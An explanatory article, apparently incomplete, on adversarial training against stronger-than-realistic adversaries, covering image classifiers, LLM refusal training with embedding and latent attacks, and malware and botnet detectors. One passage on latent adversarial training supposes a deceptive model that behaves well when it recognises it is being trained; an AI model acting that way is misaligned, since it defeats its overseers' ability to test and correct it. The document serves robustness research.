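# When is it justified to train an AI system against a stronger-than-realistic adversary?

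## What a stronger-than-realistic adversary is, and what it can cost or save

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to break. During training, a search procedure called the adversary looks for a change that makes the model fail, and the developer trains the model to behave correctly despite it. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a tiny change to it. Developers of language models now use the method to stop their models from complying with disguised or reworded harmful requests.

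The adversary used in training doesn't have to resemble the attackers that the finished system will meet. Someone who reaches a chatbot through a web page can only send it text. During training, however, the developer has access to the whole network and can let the adversary alter the numbers that the network computes from the text, or even the network's parameters. These are called impossible attacks because no one can carry them out on the deployed system. Training against them sometimes protects a model from attacks that people can carry out, and often takes far less computation than searching for those attacks directly. At other times it only makes the model worse at its ordinary work.

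### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can change, what they know and how much effort they can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal. It argues that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify, because an attacker without limits can always win, for instance by flipping bits in the network's weights. Attack success rates (the share of attempts on which an attack gets the behaviour it seeks) also depend on the threat model, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing them across different threat models. The same model could have a rate of 5% against people typing text and 60% against an adversary inside the network.

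Early research on image classifiers was often vague about who the attacker was. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most defence papers studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. One real attacker they describe illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. This person has no reason to keep changes to the video small, because viewers will tolerate cropping or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can enjoy the fight.

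The usual training adversary for images is allowed to change every pixel by a barely visible amount. Unlike the boxing pirate, it can use full knowledge of the model to set each pixel precisely, but it cannot crop the image. An adversary can therefore be stronger than a realistic one in some ways and weaker in others.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

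$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, such as a picture, and y is its correct label. θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a wrong answer. The adversary adds a change δ to the input, and S is the set of changes it can make. In the standard image case, S contains every change that alters each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget.

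The inner maximum in the formula is the loss under the worst change in S. The expectation E averages this loss over examples from the data distribution D. The outer minimization finds the parameters that make the average as low as possible.

In practice the two halves alternate. The adversary computes how the loss changes with each part of the input, adjusts δ by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves δ back into S if the step took it outside, and repeats. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD. The developer then updates θ on the altered examples, as in ordinary training.

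The same objective works for language models, with a different loss. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, pair each harmful prompt with a safe answer and a harmful one. The adversary looks for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, and training then makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. One of their two methods also adds a loss term for ordinary conversations. Earlier work had found that without such a term, a model can end up refusing every request.

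### Four ways to exceed reality

An adversary can be unrealistic in its access, its knowledge, its search effort or the situations it presents.

Access means what the adversary may change, and by how much. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g. Ordinary adversarial training adds a change δ to the input x and computes g(f(x + δ)). Their method adds δ to the network's hidden activations instead, computing g(f(x) + δ). They want protection against failures that nobody has thought of yet, and they say they are not worried about an attacker who can reach those activations. Other developers let the adversary change word embeddings (the vectors into which a language model converts pieces of text) or the model's weights. An adversary also has more access than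 is realistic if its budget ε, which limits the size of δ, is larger than any real attacker's.

Researchers so often give the adversary more knowledge than a real attacker would have that they hardly remark on it. PGD needs the model's parameters to compute its steps, so training against it means assuming an attacker with white-box access, even when the developer plans to keep the parameters secret. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should expect the enemy to learn how the system works. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a less informed one, but the reverse is not true. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a defence which relies on obscurity fails once someone uncovers the secret.

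A training adversary can search for attacks more or less thoroughly than a real attacker would. A developer with a large cluster can try more attacks than a user who pays for each query. But the training adversary has to find new attacks for each batch, while a determined person may spend weeks on a single attack. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that finding attacks made of real text requires evaluating many candidates, which takes a lot of compute inside a training loop.

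Lastly, a developer may want to train on situations that will never arise or that no one can stage convincingly. One reason, given in the post *Latent Adversarial Training*, is that a deceptive model might behave well in training because it recognises that it is being trained. The developer would therefore want inputs that trick it into acting as if it were already deployed.

Developers often end up with impossible attacks because they use relaxation, a technique from mathematical optimisation that replaces a hard search with an easier one by dropping some of the constraints. Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens (pieces of text) to a prompt and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions, with no smooth path from one to the next. Xhonneux and colleagues instead searched over small continuous changes to the embeddings, where they could follow gradients. Almost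 none of the points in such a search correspond to any text. Their training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searched over text.

Casper and colleagues relax the limits on the adversary for a different reason. They think it is useful to include hidden states that no real input can produce, because doing so may cover failures that a search over inputs would miss.

### What a larger attack set guarantees

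The formal case for relaxation is short. Let R be the set of changes that a real attacker can make and T the set that the training adversary can make. If T contains all of R, then for any model and any example

$$\max_{\delta\in R} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in T} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

because the worst change in R is also a member of T. If the developer can bring the right-hand side close to zero, every real attack fails, including the ones that nobody has listed.

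But the right-hand side may be far from zero. Mądry and colleagues discuss an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy for ε = 0.7, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. An adversary that can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. The reported accuracy was that high only because the test used a weak attack. The inequality still holds, but it gives the same bad worst case for good and bad classifiers and doesn't show how either would perform against a smaller change.

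Training a model to minimise a worst case it cannot handle can also do damage. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong adversary, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training. A language model can fail similarly by opening every response with a refusal, and *Adversarial Self-Distillation* points out that such a model looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation.

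The guarantee also assumes that the adversary finds the true maximum and that T contains R, and these assumptions seldom hold in full. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so any measured worst case may be too optimistic. In Xhonneux and colleagues' method, the embedding changes move the tokens already in the prompt by a small distance, whereas a person can append new tokens, so T is vast but does not include the text attacks of interest. Any protection against those attacks is transfer, meaning robustness that carries over to a kind of attack not used in training. Only an experiment can show whether transfer occurs.

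Training against one kind of attack does not always protect a model against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score text, including the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Training on embedding changes or token substitutions did not reliably help against content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra material.

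### The factor of safety

Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, made a less formal argument based on engineering. Engineers design and test systems to withstand more stress than they expect in use. For example, a building with a factor of safety of five can bear five times its maximum expected load. Casper proposed treating language models the same way, by attacking their activations and making small changes to their weights. He presented it as an untested hypothesis that a model that survives such attacks will also resist unforeseen text attacks.

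Engineers do not always choose a safety factor as high as five. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a default of 1.5 for transport aeroplanes, where extra structure adds weight that the aircraft has to lift. In a learned model, the equivalent of added weight is lost capability, since the same parameters have to do the ordinary work and resist the attacks. *SORA* (2026) reports this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the pixel change allowed in training attacks rose from 4/255 to 16/255 of the pixel range, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 87.9% to 67.7% with the paper's own method, and from 87.4% to 61.2% with an older one.

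A model trained against large changes may do worse against small ones than a model trained only against small ones. This is another difference from buildings, since a beam that can carry five tonnes can certainly carry one. *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens. In practice, training leaves the error under attack well above zero. If training could always drive that error to nearly zero, a developer should always pick a large ε, because robustness to small changes would follow. In the paper's example, two groups of points lie on either side of a line, each with a margin of 1.75. Training with ε = 1 finds nearly the right line. With ε = 4, no line can keep every point on its correct side after the adversary has moved the points, and training produces a badly distorted boundary.

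How much excess is too much? Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a series of networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and attacked each one at several strengths. These are their accuracies for one type of network, ResNet18:

| Training budget | Accuracy against a 2/255 attack | Accuracy against a 4/255 attack |
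|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 56.4% |
| 4/255 | 79.1% | 65.5% |
| 8/255 | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| 12/255 | 71.0% | 65.2% |

In both columns, the best training budget is about twice the strength of the attack, and a budget well above that lowers accuracy. Sridhar and colleagues call the moderate excess "overdesigning". *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) offers some theoretical support with its result that robustness on new data generally requires a somewhat larger budget in training than in testing.

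*Make Some Noise* (2022), by contrast, found that all the fast methods it tested, whose adversary takes only one gradient step, did best overall when the training and test budgets were equal. With one method, accuracy against an 8/255 attack fell from 46.1% to zero when the training budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. The weak one-step search probably caused at least part of this. Mądry and colleagues had already found that at large budgets a network can overfit to the narrow range of examples that a one-step attack produces, and gain no robustness to a more thorough search.

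A developer who worries about underestimating the attacker still has a reason to train against one somewhat stronger than expected. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in accuracy as soon as the attacker's budget exceeds the one used in training. To address this, the paper gradually raises the training budget for each example until an attack succeeds or the budget reaches a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues similarly adjust the budget for each example. This protects against stronger attacks where the data allow it, without forcing the model to fit examples it cannot get right.

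Adversarial training does not always reduce capability. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that it improved accuracy on ordinary inputs when training data were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it when data were plentiful. In the 2026 work on text scoring, many forms of adversarial training improved the models' ordinary performance, though the pattern was less clear for reward models.

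### A worked example with two rules

Tsipras and colleagues also built a simple mathematical setting in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Working through it with specific numbers shows how too strong an adversary can lead to the wrong choice, and when the same choice makes sense as insurance.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 101 features. One hundred of the features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. The other feature is strong and equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The adversary can shift every feature by up to ε. Because the strong feature is either +1 or −1, no shift smaller than 1 can flip its sign.

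Suppose the learner must choose between two rules. Rule A averages the 100 weak features and predicts the sign of the average. Rule B uses only the strong feature.

Rule B is right 95% of the time whatever the adversary does. For Rule A, the average of the weak features has mean 0.3y and variance 1/100, so its standard deviation is 0.1. The adversary's best move is to push every weak feature by ε towards the wrong answer, which brings the mean down to 0.3 − ε in the direction of the correct label. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

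$$\text{accuracy of Rule A} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3-\varepsilon}{0.1}\right)$$

| Shift ε | (0.3 − ε) / 0.1 | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 3 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 95% |
| 0.6 | −3 | 0.1% | 95% |

Training against a shift of 0.6 forces the model to learn Rule B, because Rule A is almost always wrong at that shift. If real attackers can manage only 0.1, this is a mistake, because the model scores 95% under attack instead of 97.7% and loses 4.9 points on unattacked inputs. The two rules score equally under attack at a shift of about 0.136.

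The developer may not be sure of the attacker's limit, though. Say that attackers can reach 0.25 with probability p and otherwise only 0.1. Under attack, Rule A then has an expected accuracy of

$$97.7\,(1-p) + 69.1\,p \;=\; 97.7 - 28.6\,p$$

in percentage points. Rule B does better when 97.7 − 28.6p is less than 95, which happens when p is greater than about 2.7/28.6, or 9.5%. Above that probability, training against the stronger adversary pays as insurance.

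A developer will rarely know p precisely. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need safety factors because some dangers can't be given a meaningful probability. Even so, the break-even figure makes the judgement easier, because the developer only has to decide whether the danger's probability is above or below about one in ten.

The calculation ignores mixtures of the rules. One mixture starts from the average of the weak features, adds 0.1 if the strong feature is positive, subtracts 0.1 if it is negative, and predicts the sign of the result. It scores 99.9% with no attack, 99.1% at a shift of 0.1 and 90.2% at 0.25. Rule B does better than this mixture only if p is above about 46%. Yet training against a shift of 0.6 would rule out the mixture too, since it scores only about 2% at that shift. Tsipras and colleagues prove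 that, in their setting, any rule with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% against an adversary this strong.

The calculation also leaves out the loss on unattacked inputs, because it treats every input as an attack. Even if attackers were certain to reach 0.25, Rule A would make fewer errors overall than Rule B if fewer than about 16% of inputs were attacks. That threshold treats all errors as equally harmful. If one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, Rule B can be better at a much lower rate of attack.

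## Image classifiers trained against every small pixel change

Researchers have trained image classifiers against small pixel changes for about a decade. This work provides the longest record of the benefits and drawbacks of using an unrealistic adversary.

### The standard setting

A colour picture stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel as three numbers, usually from 0 to 255. In the most common setting, the adversary may raise or lower each number by up to 8. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range. They measure a change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number.

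A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. An attacker can set each number to any of up to 17 values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture. Most of them look like slightly grainy copies of the original.

During training, the adversary searches these versions with PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses 10 steps per picture, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. To test the finished model, most researchers run AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

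Few real attackers have to keep their pixel changes within this limit. It matters only to someone whose altered picture must look like the original to a person, which a pirated video of a boxing match doesn't have to do. Someone who holds an object up to a camera can't set individual pixels, and someone who just needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong can keep taking photographs until one works.

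Robustness to small pixel changes may still be a sensible minimum requirement. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. An attacker who can do anything to a picture can also make a tiny change to it, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes will fail against that attacker too. This reasoning assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct answer, and whether that is true depends on ε.

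### The loss of ordinary accuracy

The two-rule example showed how robustness and accuracy can conflict in principle. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave developers a way to manage that conflict. They divided a model's errors under attack into examples it gets wrong even without an attack and examples it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the adversary to push them across. Their training loss, TRADES, includes a weight that sets how much ordinary accuracy to give up for fewer examples near the boundary. Many later models use TRADES, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues.

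*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared the same three networks with and without adversarial training on ImageNet. Their accuracy was between 80.4% and 82.7% with ordinary training, and adversarial training lowered it by about 10 points.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, points out that papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary model would have scored. A reader who sees an accuracy of 84% can't tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by 2 points or 10. Bunzel compares a 2-point loss to an acceptable insurance premium, whereas a 10-point loss might make the model unusable.

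Bunzel looked up ordinary models to compare with all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column averages all robust models for which Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary model of the same architecture.

| Test and budget | Most robust model: under attack | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss, same architecture |
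|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The same-architecture comparison is fairer because the best ordinary models often use different designs. But its figures come from separate publications with different training recipes.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk over time. On CIFAR-10, robust models from 2020 averaged 84.6% ordinary accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 91.4%. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues (2024), came closest to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points behind. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, similar to the mixture of rules in the worked example.

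Some gains in robustness barely reduce ordinary accuracy. All three models in the table use *MeanSparse* (2024), a step that developers add after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. On one CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.4% to 78.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.05 points.

Training larger models on more data also improves robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. Its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack was 71.0%, well above that of the best model in Bunzel's comparison.

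Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, went further, reporting robustness "at little-to-no cost" in ordinary performance. They applied adversarial training to CLIP, a type of model that classifies pictures by matching them with text descriptions. Their model scored 74.8% on ImageNet and 60.0% under a 4/255 attack, compared with 76.6% and 0% for OpenAI's ordinary CLIP.

The accuracy lost to adversarial training is harder to judge, because the robust model was larger and learned from different data. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, it scored 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for OpenAI's model. Adversarial training may not have caused that gap, since another ordinary CLIP model, trained on public data, scored only 46.5%. On sketches, the robust model did better than both. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require training the same large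 model on the same data without attacks.

### When ignoring a change is the mistake

Besides the errors on unaltered pictures described above, this training can cause a different problem when ε is large enough for a permitted change to alter what a picture really shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

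They first argue that a norm is a poor measure of what people see. In one of their examples, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph produces a change of size 19 in the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to ignore all changes up to some budget. If the budget is below 19, the classifier may still fail on the noisy goldfinch. If it is 19 or more, the classifier is trained to label the pineapple picture "goldfinch", and will get that picture wrong if it learns this perfectly.

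In general, let O(x) be the label that a person would give to picture x, and let y be its original label. The critical size is that of the smallest change that makes a person see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\neq y \text{ and } x+\Delta \text{ still shows a recognisable class}\}$$

Training with ε above ε\*(x) teaches the model to ignore a change that alters the meaning of a picture. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. It allows a new attack, in which someone deliberately makes such a change. For example, a person might change a handwritten 3 on a form into a 5 and expect the software to still read a 3.

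A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. If pictures of the same class were always closer together than pictures of different classes, one could classify any new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest neighbour.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a budget of 0.4 per pixel, an adversary can draw new strokes at 0.4 on the black background and fade the white strokes to 0.6. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, then changed the test digit's pixels towards that image as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

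Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At a budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the researcher on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%.

The robust models mostly still gave the old labels. On the digits that the program successfully changed at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same label as the people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. These percentages come from few images, but the other robust models in the comparison also did worse than the ordinary one.

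Huan Zhang and colleagues (2019) had proved that their model would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but even this guarantee didn't help. On the 100 digits the program altered, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turn one digit into another.

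In these experiments, even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to meaningful changes than an ordinary network. The harm also extended further beyond the training budget than the protection did. A network trained at 0.3 gains little robustness to ordinary attacks at 0.4, but one trained at 0.2 was worse than an ordinary network at noticing meaningful changes of 0.3 and above.

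Standard tests miss the problem because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so a network can do well by relying on crude features. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset. An adversary that can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can't push a black pixel above 0.5 or a white one below it, so the feature looks perfectly robust. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data reduced the excessive invariance, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

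### Pictures that people also get wrong

The MNIST results may still be relevant to photographs, even though the MNIST budget of 0.4 is more than twelve times the 8/255 usually used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, only about three times that usual budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem at 8/255. Their very robust CIFAR-10 classifier had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, failing on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those pictures. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371, human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%.

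The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer as the network. For example, if the attack made a horse look like another animal, the network was marked wrong for naming that animal even when people saw it too. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5%.

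The 90% figure is rough because it comes from three raters, all from the research team. But it matches a separate estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computation developers used. Reaching human level by scale alone would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024.

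This limits how much robust accuracy is worth seeking, because a classifier that scored 100% at 8/255 would have to give the original label to hundreds of pictures that people no longer see that way. Training probably already pushes models toward doing this, since Bartoldson and colleagues saw early signs that attacks used during training also produce invalid pictures. They also cite a finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so the problem may grow as classifiers improve.

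It also weakens the case for treating resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement. A good classifier has to withstand those changes only if they don't change the correct answer, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a strong attack does change it for roughly 7% of the test pictures.

### Realism against measurement

Much research has used this setting even though real attackers don't keep their changes within ε, and some changes within ε shouldn't be ignored. Gilmer and colleagues dismissed such problems as toy games. They wanted researchers to start from an actual attacker and work out what that person can do.

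Work on language models has moved towards more realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers now usually let the attacker type anything, and some also allow changes to the model's weights. This leaves no agreed limit on the attacks that a defence must stop. It is also hard to define a successful attack, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence will get harmful text back without revealing a new weakness.

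As a result, robustness is harder to measure in language models than in image classifiers. With images, researchers can follow gradients to attacks that are close to the worst case and stronger than those people find by hand. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, people were still finding attacks on language models that automated methods missed, so a defence could pass every automated test and still be weak. They also warn that studies often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that an attack can fool this model too.

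They answer by separating two reasons for the research. A demonstration against a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, such as small pixel changes, where researchers can compare methods and build on earlier results. They add that if the field can't solve these problems, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

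The history of the image problem supports their argument about measurement. Tramèr and colleagues could show what was wrong with a certified defence because its designers had stated exactly how large a pixel change it was meant to withstand. Years of results on the same test also let Bartoldson and colleagues estimate a ceiling on robust accuracy.

But a good research problem isn't necessarily a good training target for a product. Someone who gives up eight points of accuracy in a deployed classifier needs evidence that the protection extends to attacks people will actually try.

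### Protection beyond the training attack

There is some evidence that training against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel slightly, also helps against other attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their billion-parameter model only against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested it against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total amount of change and so can alter a few pixels heavily. The model beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points on ℓ2 attacks and 13 on ℓ1 attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) had already found that small changes to a network's architecture and training improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved generalization to other attacks even more.

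However, this transfer is between similar attacks. All three norms describe an attacker who edits pixels by limited amounts, not one who crops a picture or places a sticker on an object. Transfer can fail even between such similar attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training against one type of small change reduced robustness to another. Casper and colleagues tried to get broader protection by attacking an image classifier's hidden activations, and the section on activations below covers that experiment.

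Robust classifiers might also learn to classify images more as people do, which would help against many attacks at once. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently. For instance, one classifier labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

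Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so their average agreement had to be 50%, and the result shows only that none of the four consistently agreed with people. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack were no closer to people than the rest.

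The pictures were far outside the range of small pixel changes that adversarial training covers. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary classifiers, so their study can't show whether adversarial training helped. They cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues (2020), which used simpler pictures. When a robust model and an ordinary one classified a picture differently, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training may bring a classifier closer to human judgement, but it evidently leaves a large gap.

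### Robust models as a source of attacks

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can build an attack on a different one, called a surrogate, and hope the attack also works on the target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates. They compared adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures with ordinary versions. In the main experiment, they built attacks on four small networks of each kind and tried them on eight larger networks of each kind. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

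| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The type of surrogate made a difference of about 6 points for ordinary targets and 35 points for robust ones. Robust targets did better than ordinary ones against attacks from ordinary surrogates, but worse against attacks from robust surrogates. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks learn similar features and therefore share weaknesses. If so, a developer who publishes a robust classifier also gives attackers a better tool for attacking other developers' robust classifiers.

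The attacks in this experiment had a budget of 16/255, twice what is usual for CIFAR-10 and four times what is usual for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues mention a change of that size that made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Awad and colleagues didn't ask people to label their attacked pictures, so some of the failures may be pictures whose correct label had changed. Repeating the experiment at 4/255, with human labels, would show how much of the effect remains at the strength developers usually train against.

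## Malware, botnet and deepfake detectors: impossible and possible attacks compared

Any change to the pixels of a picture gives another picture that someone could save and upload. A malware detector, however, usually examines a list of features, which are measurements extracted from a file, such as its size or the functions it calls. An adversary that edits this list directly can easily produce a combination of features that no working program has.

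Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, give an example from PDF files, which can carry malicious code. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker who only adds objects can't lower the size feature. In network traffic, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. For Android, *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition in which each app is represented by up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features. Changing a "no" to a "yes" means adding real code, and changing a "yes" to a "no" may remove something the malware needs.

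Researchers call edits to the list feature-space attacks and edits to the program itself problem-space attacks. Problem-space attacks are much slower because the attacker has to build a real file and check that it still works. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues timed both on Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). PGD, a feature-space attack, took 0.002 seconds per example, and a problem-space attack took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 training examples take 3 seconds in feature space and about 19 hours in problem space.

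To compare the two kinds of training directly, researchers can train one copy of a detector on impossible attacks and another on possible ones, then test both against possible attacks.

### One experiment on three tasks

Dyrmishi and colleagues did this for three tasks, using the same number of attacks in both kinds of training.

The first task was to classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes letters, as in "pKorly". The team counted it as unrealistic, though not strictly impossible since anyone can type that, because a spelling checker would catch it. The checker they tried removed 87% of the successful DeepWordBug attacks but only 7% of TextFooler's.

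The second task was detecting traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack was PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the arithmetic rules for traffic features. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together so that the rules still hold.

For the third task, Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and MoEvA2, which runs an evolutionary search over features.

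The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Task and realistic attack | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News stories, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
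| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% (PGD) | 95.2% |

On text, training on the unrealistic attack gave partial protection. It produced 12% to 56% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did, a range that includes results on a second synonym attack that neither model had trained on. Training four times as long didn't close the gap.

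On botnets, PGD training worked as well as FENCE training and reduced ordinary performance less. Neris is the most convincing case, because its detector failed against every attack before adversarial training. The Rbot detector was poor to begin with, with an AUC of 63.5%. AUC measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, and guessing gives 50%.

Training on unrealistic attacks did not help the Windows malware detector. The detector was a random forest, which lacks the gradients PGD needs, so the team ran PGD on a separate neural network. This may have weakened PGD training, but MoEvA2 needs no gradients and did no better. Making MoEvA2 obey the known rules for the features did not help, and neither did using four times as many examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic attacks don't help at a small scale, generating more of them won't help either.

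### Direction, size and spread

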